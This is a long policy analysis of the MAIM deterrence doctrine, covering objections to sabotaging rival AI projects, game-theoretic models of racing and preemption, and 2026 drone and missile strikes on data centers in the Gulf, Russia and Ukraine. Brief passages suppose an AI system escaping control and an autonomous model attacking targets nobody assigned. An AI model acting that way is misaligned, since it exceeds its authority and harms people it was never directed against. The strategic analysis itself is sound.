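The case for attacking depends on how much harm a rival's lead would do, and several critics think Hendrycks and his colleagues exaggerate that harm. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney describe a period in which China stayed only about six months behind the United States while AI advanced at a pace both could adapt to. China could very likely steal a leading model. A country that protected its nuclear forces well enough could still retaliate against a rival with better AI.

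In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney argues that a state can protect its nuclear command system from most cyberattacks by keeping it physically disconnected from outside networks. An AI might devise stranger methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, but Delaney thinks these would probably miss some of the arsenal and leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Jervis thought a few dozen surviving warheads were enough to ruin a country, so by his standard even a superintelligent AI would not make a first strike worthwhile.

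Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would still have to make things. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

The advocates answer all three critics by pointing to a recursion, which weakens some of the critics' points more than others. Stealing a model helps less if the leader's research is running ten times as fast, because a copy taken a month ago is ten months of ordinary progress out of date. The thief could start a recursion of its own, but that would spread the danger that sabotage was supposed to prevent. The point about nuclear retaliation is harder to dismiss, because a scientific breakthrough in a data center would not by itself make missiles at sea easier to find. Someone would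 still have to build the sensors and weapons, and the other side might notice.

This disagreement can determine whether an attack is worthwhile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a government puts its loss at 100 if the rival's lead proves decisive and 20 if it does not. It expects a maiming attack to bring a loss of 50, mainly because of the risk of war. If the attack would permanently end the rival's project, attacking lowers the government's expected loss when the lead has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being decisive. But if the rival has an even chance of rebuilding and finishing, the government still expects half the original loss on top of the 50. Attacking then gains it nothing, even if it is certain that the lead would be decisive.

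### Hundreds of targets or a few

Mazarr first criticized MAIM in an essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He now repeats their objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is correct, the threat is as hard to believe as the American promise during the Cold War to defend Hamburg by destroying Soviet cities.

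The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants. Destroying a large country's whole capacity to develop AI might well mean hitting hundreds of sites. Interrupting one recursion might mean hitting a handful, because only a few sites have enough chips in one place to run the largest projects. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* considers a future in which much of a country's economy depends on "a few dozen high-powered digital megacampuses." It points out that data centers inside the United States or China would be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks, but that protection comes from fear of escalation, not the number of buildings. Sabotage by cyberattack or through the supply chain might not require hitting any buildings.

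A narrower attack is easier to threaten but accomplishes less. Suppose the leading project uses a fifth of a country's AI chips. If an attacker destroys that fifth, the government can seize the rest and give them to the same researchers, who may still have copies of the weights. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* modeled this problem and found that even extensive attacks on computing power would delay AI development by roughly one to five years. Nationalizing the surviving chips could offset much of the delay.

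That estimate comes from one model, which covers only attacks on computing power, so killing researchers or cutting off chip production might add to the delay. The estimated delay is already longer than most estimates for the June 2025 attacks on Iran. The post concludes that using such attacks to hold AI development still indefinitely would be "incredibly risky and counterproductive." Hendrycks and Khoja want only to gain some years, so a delay of this length might be enough if governments used the time to reach an agreement. Without an agreement, the attacker would have to strike again. The United States and Israel did so in Iran after eight months, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

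### The missing threshold

For a deterrent threat to work, the other side has to know what to avoid. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

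Hendrycks and Khoja reply that *Superintelligence Strategy* does name a threshold, the intelligence recursion. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help. They concede that a vague label such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work as a threshold.

Recursion is a better threshold than AGI, but its boundary is still unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from today's research, in which AI systems assist people, but many arrangements fall between the two. AI systems might write all the code and design most of the experiments while a researcher approves each experiment, or approves a batch once a week. A limit on how much of its research a company may automate looks much more like Schelling's "some gas" than his "no gas."

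The threshold may also come too late. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. Even then, the rival must discover the recursion, decide what to do and prepare an attack before it can act. If these steps take five months, a six-month recursion leaves one month to attack, while a four-month recursion would finish before the rival could attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that inspections could support earlier thresholds with wider safety margins, but this requires rivals to cooperate before deterrence has given them a reason to.

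They also reply that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work despite relying on imprecise words like "reasonable".

These comparisons are weaker than they look. Both sides would recognize a blackout because it is public, but a recursion would take place inside a rival's data centers. Courts settle disagreements about what "reasonable" means, but the United States and China would have no court, only further talks. If those talks failed, Hendrycks and Khoja would let early acts of sabotage show that a line had been crossed. This would move the ambiguity from the threshold to the sabotage.

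### Losing a project and giving it up

Rehman and his colleagues also ask why a threat to destroy a project would persuade anyone to abandon it. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting AI development would leave a state essentially as badly off as a maiming attack would, because it loses its program in both cases. Abecassis similarly doubts that an attack would do enough harm to stop a determined rival.

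The objection is easiest to see in a formula. Let V be the value of finishing the project, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and D any damage the attack does beyond ending the project. A state that gives up gets zero. Racing is worth more than giving up when

(1 − s) × V > s × D.

If D is zero, a state gains by racing unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If V is 100 and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of working, D must exceed 25 for the threat to deter. Some extra damage is likely, because the state would lose the money it had spent and perhaps data centers that ordinary businesses relied on. A missile attack might also lead to a wider war, which would raise D considerably but be just as dangerous for the attacker.

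Hendrycks and Khoja persuasively argue that MAIM can be useful without making a rival give up. By tying sabotage to the riskiest methods, other states can push the rival toward safer ones. Suppose a recursion is worth 100 to the rival but has an 80 percent chance of provoking successful sabotage, so its expected value is 20. A slower method, with people supervising each step, is worth 40 and has a 10 percent chance of provoking successful sabotage, so its expected value is 36. The rival chooses the slower method even if sabotage would do little damage beyond stopping the project.

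This works only if the rival believes the slower method is safe from attack. If it puts the chance of sabotage under the slower method at 60 percent, that method is worth 16 and the recursion becomes the better gamble. The Foster group's limited nuclear options depended on the same kind of trust. But MAIM starts from the claim that a state will not accept a rival's large advantage in AI, however the rival gained it. A government that takes this claim seriously has little reason to think slowing down will protect it once it is far ahead.

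Mazarr points out that a country could also escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before the attack came and using it to block the attack. In the formula, moving faster lowers s, so the threat can make haste more attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival that ignored warnings and protected its project against sabotage would reveal its intentions, and other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps." They do not specify those steps, but against a project that had already withstood sabotage, the next step would presumably involve a larger attack.

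Wildeford and Delaney raised a related doubt about whether a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that it does not have to, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project no matter who carries it out. That is true when sabotage serves as an obstacle, but not when it serves as a warning, since a company that blames its own engineers for a failed training run does not know it has been warned.

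### Whether states already think this way

Hendrycks and Khoja regard many of these objections as complaints about the race to superintelligence, which would be dangerous even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war in any case, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war to falling permanently behind. If they are right that states are already inclined to attack, rules and warnings could only help.

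Game theory offers this view some support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. This result depends on the payoffs, which retaliation can change. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side and sabotaging a cooperative rival is worth 4. If retaliation would lower the saboteur's payoff by 2, sabotage is worth only 2, and each side does better to cooperate with a cooperative rival. Both countries have nuclear weapons and will deal with each other for a long time, so each has ample means to retaliate.

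Mazarr finds little sign that either government is planning such attacks. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while investing in their own AI and making their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues that the United States should deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. If neither government now sees maiming attacks as a normal option, a public doctrine of threatening them could create some of the danger it is supposed to control. However, Mazarr's evidence comes from a time when neither side feared imminent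 defeat, and he accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change these attitudes.

By August 2026, at least one Washington research institute, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was asking the US government to study the question. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes defines AGI as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He assumes a world in which AGI exists or is about to, without judging whether that world will come about, and calls his method informed speculation.

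One option for stopping a rival is sabotage, "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations," according to passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." His final option, missiles and bombs, would "carry the most escalation risk," he says. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* repeats his observation that conventional munitions can destroy data centers.

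His hope about cyberattacks deserves some skepticism. TechRadar finds it reasonable because China has carried out many cyberattacks on American infrastructure. But those attacks did not deprive the United States of anything its leaders considered vital to national survival. If AGI is important enough to justify sabotage, the country that loses it may think retaliation is justified too.

None of the study's nine recommendations calls for an attack, but the press made the study sound more warlike than it is. TechRadar's headline presents bombing as Stokes's advice, and the article says he treats AGI as inevitable. The recommendation closest to an attack is for an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. Another is for the government to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and a third is for diplomatic channels with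 China that would cover AGI. CNAS also doubts a central premise of MAIM, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable.

These qualifications did little to reassure Chinese commentators. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an opinion piece in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, treated the study as advocacy of military strikes and emphasized Stokes's White House background and the institute's ties to the government. A newspaper has its own reasons for sounding outraged, and the piece does not show what Chinese leaders believe. But it illustrates how hard it is to discuss such an attack in public without appearing to threaten one, particularly since Iran had already struck several Amazon data centers earlier that year.

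## The strikes on data centers in 2026

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers on March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with it and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Amazon uses the sites for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents storage and computing power to banks, governments and other customers. They were among many targets in the barrage of drones and missiles that Iran fired at the Gulf states in retaliation (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). By October, Russia and Ukraine were bombing each other's data centers too. These strikes are the best evidence so far of what happens when a state bombs the kind of building that AI depends on, although neither war was about superintelligence.

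### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Shahed drones, which are cheap and explode on impact, hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on a large data center. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to an AWS statement in Fortune (2026). Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes that damage to debris from a downed drone, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the site. The strikes damaged buildings, disrupted their power supply, and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage.

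AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers, so that customers can carry on in one zone if another fails. The drones knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain, Triggers Power Disruption*. More than 109 services failed or slowed down, affecting several large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem.

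Zones protect well against accidents. If each of the three had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, two or more would fail in the same month only about 3 times in 10,000. That figure doesn't apply to an attack, because an attacker can hit two zones on the same morning.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS warned almost immediately of a "prolonged" recovery. AWS also urged customers to move their work to other regions. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March.

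About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies as possible military targets in the Gulf. The Revolutionary Guards, the branch of the Iranian military that claimed the March attacks, published a list of 29 technology sites, according to a CNN report relayed by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Iran then threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion data center. Of these episodes, this came closest to a threat against a frontier AI project, because OpenAI had agreed to be the data center's first tenant. Iran did not carry out the threat, but the project has still run into trouble. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September, and the UAE was reportedly reviewing the plan. The damage to Amazon's sites may have worried investors more than the threat did.

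In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but they were exchanging fire again within weeks. On July 21, the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) notes that nobody could independently verify the claim. Iranian media presented the attack as retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes*. The Guards made a similar claim a few days later, and neither Amazon nor Bahrain immediately commented on either claim. CNN, however, counted at least five data centers in the region that Iran and the United States had attacked, and its count included a second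 missile attack on the Bahrain site. If that count is right, the United States had also begun to target data centers.

The outage lasted far longer than most cloud failures, which usually end within hours. In *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, BenLurkin (2026) reposted part of a news report in mid-September saying that a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline and that Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs. The later attacks may have caused some of the delay in Bahrain. AWS also told customers that month that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies that were still accessible. AWS promised to replace the damaged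 equipment and has not charged for services in the affected regions since the attack.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia struck several data centers in and around Kyiv in September 2026. Its defense ministry said the centers processed intelligence or carried communications for the Ukrainian armed forces and security services. One attack cut off internet access for 100,000 households, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026).

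Ukraine answered in October, targeting Yandex first. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, a large cloud service and one of the country's two leading AI models. The dates of the first four strikes below come from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*, and the date of the last comes from *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026), in the Russian technology outlet CNews.

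| Date | Site | Owner | What the owner reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire, site shut down |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of operation |
| October 11 | Vladimir region | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Attack confirmed, services normal |
| By October 18 | Near St. Petersburg | VK, a social media company | Services normal |

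Yandex lost all or part of three of its five large data centers in four days. Connectivity on its network fell to about 70 percent of normal after the first strike, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). The Kaluga site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the FP-1 drone, said its drones had hit the site (Interfax-Ukraine, *Fire Point*). Russians had trouble sending email and making payments, and people as far away as Serbia and Kazakhstan complained that they could not order taxis through the Yandex app.

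Immediately after the second strike, Yandex changed its user agreement so that it would not be liable for outages caused by drones or shelling, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*.

The Sberbank site was still under construction. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, develops GigaChat, the country's other leading AI model. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026) values the project at 30 billion rubles, or about $360 million, and gives its completion date as 2027. The site is also due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer. Few services depend on an unfinished site, so striking one disrupts little, but it can still be expensive for the owner. The bank said that its services were running normally, though some users reported problems with GigaChat. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's biggest data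 centre* (2026) notes that the site is next to the Balakovo nuclear power plant, so a drone that missed could have hit the plant.

Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russian ones. A senior official told a reporter that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game, according to the Armenian site Mitk.am. If Ukraine also wanted to make Russia stop, it had not succeeded by December. The Russian defense ministry claimed a strike on another Ukrainian data center in November, and CNews reported a drone attack on one in Dnipro on the night of December 2. The Ukrainian campaign also widened, reaching facilities linked to Russia's Federal Tax Service by November, and the October strikes had covered six regions, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*.

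### What the strikes destroyed and what survived

In November, Yandex said that it had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and that the remaining 2.84 percent was permanently lost. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. The Tom's Hardware article *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex then turned backups on by default and opened a new cloud zone without saying where it was.

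A Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost on September 23, but only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. MiroHost's president gave this account to Scientific American, whose article Interfax-Ukraine translated. Capacity in Poland has an advantage over a second site in Kyiv because Russia could not bomb it without attacking a NATO member.

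In all three cases, the data that was permanently lost had no copy elsewhere. Model weights are unlikely to be lost that way, because a company that has spent billions of dollars training a model can easily afford to store its weights in several places.

Some of the hardware may even have survived. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicted that the strikes would set back Russian AI because they hit the data centers that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) presented the strikes in the same way. Yandex later said that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to other sites, according to UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers*. No outsider has confirmed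 this, and a company in wartime has reason to play down its losses. If Yandex is right, the drones put much of the country's largest internet company out of action without damaging the equipment that mattered most for AI.

The operators of Russian bots, the automated accounts that spread propaganda, presumably moved their software to other servers even faster. President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the strikes had reduced the bots' activity, but Ukraine's own Center for Countering Disinformation found that the networks aimed at foreign audiences were back in about 12 hours and those aimed at Ukrainians within two days. It counted 2,231 posts from suspicious accounts on October 9 and 4,711 on October 11, more than before the first strike.

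Buildings and chips are slower to replace. Mediasat estimated that rebuilding Yandex's data centers would take up to six months if Ukraine did not hit them again. According to Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher interviewed for an article carried by Mitk.am, Russia has to import most of the equipment, which sanctions and high world demand make difficult. He added that nobody really knew how bad the damage was. Moscow also had only about 50 megawatts of unused data center capacity, less than the Kaluga site alone was designed to use.

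President Vladimir Putin responded within weeks by ordering private data centers to set aside 10 percent of their capacity, which operators must hand over within 24 hours if the government asks for it. The United States or China could blunt an attack on its computing power by nationalizing the surviving chips, and Putin's decree is a modest version of that step. Some Russian companies have started looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

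### How far these were from attacks on an AI project

The attackers had little trouble finding their targets. A large data center takes years to build, and its address is usually public. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that such sites are also too big to hide and cannot be moved when threatened. Data center security has mostly focused on keeping intruders out of the building, which does not stop a drone. Frontier AI sites have the same weaknesses on a larger scale. Project Rainier, the Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, about twelve times the capacity of Kaluga.

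None of the sites that Iran, Russia or Ukraine hit was part of a frontier AI project. The Amazon and Yandex sites mainly served ordinary businesses. Russia is also well behind in AI, by six to nine months according to Sberbank and three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university. Destroying every Yandex supercomputer would not have changed who reached superintelligence first.

No attacker said it was trying to stop a rival from developing a more powerful AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said Amazon's data centers supported American military and intelligence networks, and Russia said much the same about the Ukrainian sites. The laws of war encourage such explanations. Kubo Mačák, an expert on humanitarian law whom Mitk.am quotes, said a data center is a legitimate target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.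 He thought a data center running military AI tools might qualify. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, thought the strikes on Yandex probably broke the law.

The strikes are also weak evidence of whether a state would bomb a data center in peacetime. A peacetime strike might start a war, while a government already at war with its rival is suffering most of the losses anyway, so a strike might add little to them. Iran had just lost its supreme leader when it attacked Amazon, and Ukraine had been under Russian attack for more than four years when it attacked Yandex. An American or Chinese leader thinking of bombing the other country's AI project in peacetime would also have to decide whether to risk starting a war.

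## Whether threats to AI projects create use-or-lose and first-strike pressure

Wohlstetter and Schelling worried about crises in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centers during wars that had already begun, so their strikes are weak evidence of whether threats to AI projects would produce such a crisis. The risk depends largely on whether destroying a project would weaken its owner's ability to retaliate, and whether the owner could gain anything by using the project before an attack.

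### Retaliation after a maiming attack

A missile in a silo is both a target and a weapon, so an attacker who destroys it has one less missile to fear. But a country's means of attacking a rival's AI project are usually separate from its own AI project. Its missiles are at military bases or at sea, its cyber units work in government buildings, and an agent who corrupts a training run may work for the rival's company. If China destroyed the largest American data centers, the United States could still destroy China's.

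Suppose an American president puts the loss from being struck first at 50, mostly from damage to the AI project and the businesses that share its data centers. If she strikes first, China's missiles and cyber units survive and retaliate, so she still expects to lose 45. The threshold L1/L2 is 45/50, or 90 percent, the same as in the earlier example of two countries that could hit only each other's cities. If she thinks a Chinese attack is 50 percent likely, her expected loss is 25 if she waits and 45 if she strikes, so she waits.

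Secrecy gives a government that fears an attack no extra reason to preempt by sabotaging a rival's AI project. The sabotage would leave China's missiles and cyber units untouched, so China could still strike if it was about to, and if it was not, the president would have risked discovery for nothing. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mazarr's colleague Karl Mueller points out that the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or assassination cannot retaliate until it knows who attacked. This makes secret sabotage less risky for a government that wants to stop the rival's project for its own sake, which is a preventive motive.

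### When the AI is also the weapon

This reasoning fails if frontier models themselves carry out the cyberattacks. The data centers that run them are then both targets and weapons, as missile silos are. Suppose striking first destroys most of the models that would have retaliated, which cuts L1 to 20. A country that is struck first now loses its project and much of its ability to respond, which raises L2 to 80. The threshold falls to 25 percent. At even odds of an attack, the expected loss is 40 from waiting and 20 from striking, so the president strikes. On Kent and Thaler's index, which multiplies the two sides' ratios, stability drops from 0.81 to about 0.06.

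How soon models could fill this role is uncertain. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work, which would greatly lower the barriers to cyber warfare. But lower barriers would help weak attackers most, and would not by themselves make a major power depend on its models for retaliation.

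An AI model that could attack on its own would also make mistakes more dangerous. In Schelling's model, first-strike instability starts with some probability that one side will attack when it should not, including by accident. An AI model that attacked a target nobody had assigned to it would add to that probability, and the victim would have trouble telling the attack from a deliberate one.

The United States and China are still far from a 25 percent threshold. Both have human hackers, conventional missiles and nuclear weapons that do not depend on an AI company's data centers. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a military could keep a working copy at one of its own bases. An attacker who destroyed the main training site would then stop work on the next model, but the defender could still use the current one to retaliate. L1 falls sharply only if the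 attacker can reach most of the computers able to run the model, or if a serious cyber campaign needs so many copies running at once that only the largest sites can support it. A government that ran its cyber operations from its leading AI company's biggest data center would give its rival a reason to strike there first.

Cyberattacks also create a smaller use-or-lose problem because they rely on flaws that the target has not yet found. An intelligence service that has spent two years getting into a rival's training cluster could lose access next week through a routine software update, whereas a missile would remain usable. The service therefore has some reason to act early even if nobody is threatening it.

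### What an owner could use before losing it

The commander of a threatened missile can fire it within minutes and get its full effect. The owner of a threatened AI project has several ways to act early, but none works as quickly.

An owner that expects an attack could release its model before testing it properly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that the chance of a safe system is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which that research succeeds. Under this formula, each additional month helps less than the last. If a year of research gives a 50 percent chance of a safe system, two months give only 11 percent. Nobody has measured this curve, but it shows how much safety an owner might give up by rushing.

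An owner who expects an attack also has a reason not to test for safety problems, because acting on them would mean pausing while the project was still exposed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that developers gain little from learning that a model is unsafe if they cannot delay it. The paper adds that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

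Whether rushing makes sense depends on what happens after an attack. Suppose a tested system is worth 50 to its owner on average, and a rushed one is worth −10 because of the danger of an accident. If an attack would end the project and leave the owner with zero, waiting is better however likely the attack is. But suppose the attacker would then finish its own project and dominate the owner, an outcome the owner values at −100. In that case, rushing is better if the chance of an attack exceeds 40 percent. Use-or-lose pressure is therefore strongest when one side could disable the other's project and keep its own, and much weaker when the victim could disable the attacker's project in return.

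The owner could also start an intelligence recursion early, which would be the most dangerous response. An hour's warning would be too short for this to help. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, and bombs that arrived on the first day would end it. The pressure to start early would build over months. An owner who expected an attack in six months, and thought a recursion would take four, would have reason to begin now. If a rival treated recursion as its threshold for sabotage, it would then attack sooner, so the owner's fear would help cause the attack. Even so, diplomats would have months to interrupt this process, far longer than the minutes officers have when missiles are on the way.

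Copying the weights to other sites is a much safer response, and one that no missile commander has. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding and destroying any one copy, an owner who hides ten copies in separate places has an 89 percent chance of keeping at least one. The owner can do this long before a crisis without threatening anyone. Like the cloud customers who kept backups outside the Gulf, the owner would preserve the work already done. The owner would still lose the chips needed to train a successor, but using the data center early would not prevent that loss.

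Storing copies of the weights at more sites also makes theft more likely. If a spy has a 5 percent chance per year of stealing the weights from any one site, ten sites raise the yearly chance of a theft to 40 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally believed to be at the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the strictest security would probably concentrate a project in one place, where a single military attack could destroy it. The bombers Wohlstetter studied faced the same danger when the Air Force kept them on one base, but the Air Force could disperse them without making them easier to steal.

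Theft of AI research may reduce the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals may turn to military force if they cannot keep pace by stealing American research. A company that protected its weights perfectly would remove one of its rival's alternatives to bombing.

### Whether the threat or the race causes the danger

The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were describing such pressures when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." In the passage Mazarr quotes from their essay, each government watches the other's AI project "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it sees. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) agrees that progress inside a rival's AI project is harder to observe than MAIM's advocates acknowledge.

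Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for this danger, not the threat of sabotage. They also reject the RAND analysts' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive." In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that threatens to stop it is defending itself. Katzke and Futerman cite some evidence that the race is the source of the danger. In a war game published before anyone had proposed MAIM, the states that were falling behind regularly ended up fighting, even without a doctrine of sabotage.

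A doctrine of sabotage can still make matters worse, even if it is never carried out, by making project owners more likely to mistake accidents for attacks. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips, software errors and power cuts. Suppose a project has 20 serious failures a year, none of them sabotage. If its owner wrongly blames a rival for one in a hundred, it will make a false accusation about every five years. If the rival has announced that it will sabotage such projects, the owner may blame it for one in ten, or two a year. Schelling's radar operators, who could mistake seagulls for an attack, had the same problem.

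Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that a state is no safer if it plans sabotage in silence, and that agreed rules and inspections would help owners recognize an accident. They also argue that governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason, which deterrence would provide. If the United States and China are already preparing to sabotage each other, these are good arguments for discussing it openly. If they are not, as Mazarr's reading of official attitudes suggests, the announcement creates new suspicion.

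Root offers some support to both sides. His model of American and Chinese competition became less stable when he added preemptive strikes, as the RAND analysts would expect. But both countries already sabotaged each other in the simplest version, and adding powerful new weapons or repeated rounds of play also made the model less stable.

Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be safer because each side would know where the other stood. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's solution depends on openness, but racing rivals have strong reasons to hide their progress, and even stronger ones if being ahead might get them bombed.

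Nuclear forces are on a hair trigger when leaders must decide within minutes or lose the ability to respond. Most threats to AI projects probably don't create that kind of pressure. A president who suspects sabotage of a training run can spend weeks investigating, because her missiles and cyber units will still be there when she finishes. The pressure would arise if recursive self-improvement could reach superintelligence within days, as David Abecassis thinks possible, or if AI models became the main means of retaliation.

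### A model in which catastrophe does not deter

Tan's paper, first written in December 2025, makes a more pessimistic argument about the race. He asks how valuable a prize must be before a state will take a dangerous step to win it, and compares a nuclear first strike with the deployment of AGI. Here V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from a catastrophe, and π is the chance of success. Success in the nuclear case means destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate, and in the AI case it means that the system does what its owner intends.

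A state that holds back in the nuclear case keeps the peace and loses nothing. If it strikes, it gets πV − (1 − π)D − I on average. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1, D = 100 and an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102. If the enemy protects its weapons better and the chance of success falls to 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 910. Making war more destructive raises the threshold further, which is how mutual assured destruction should work.

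In the AI case, Tan assumes that if one state holds back, its rival deploys. If the rival's system escapes control, the catastrophe falls on everyone, so the state that waited also loses (1 − π)D. This loss is the same whether the state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the winner takes the whole prize, leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/π.

| | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 |
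|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike, D = 100 | 102 | 910 |
| Nuclear first strike, D = 1,000 | 1,002 | 9,010 |
| AGI deployment, any D | 2 | 10 |

If the prize is worth 50, D is 100 and the odds are even, deploying first has an expected value of −26, so both states would be better off if neither deployed. But a state that waits while its rival deploys expects −50, so each tries to be first. Tan calls the range of prize values where this happens, here 2 to 102, the "suicide region." The region grows with D, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment a worse bet without reducing the incentive to go first.

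A state's confidence in its own safety work lowers the threshold even more. If a state thinks its system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, the threshold in this example falls to −18. Fear of catastrophe would then speed up the race, because the state would deploy a system it considered worthless just to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

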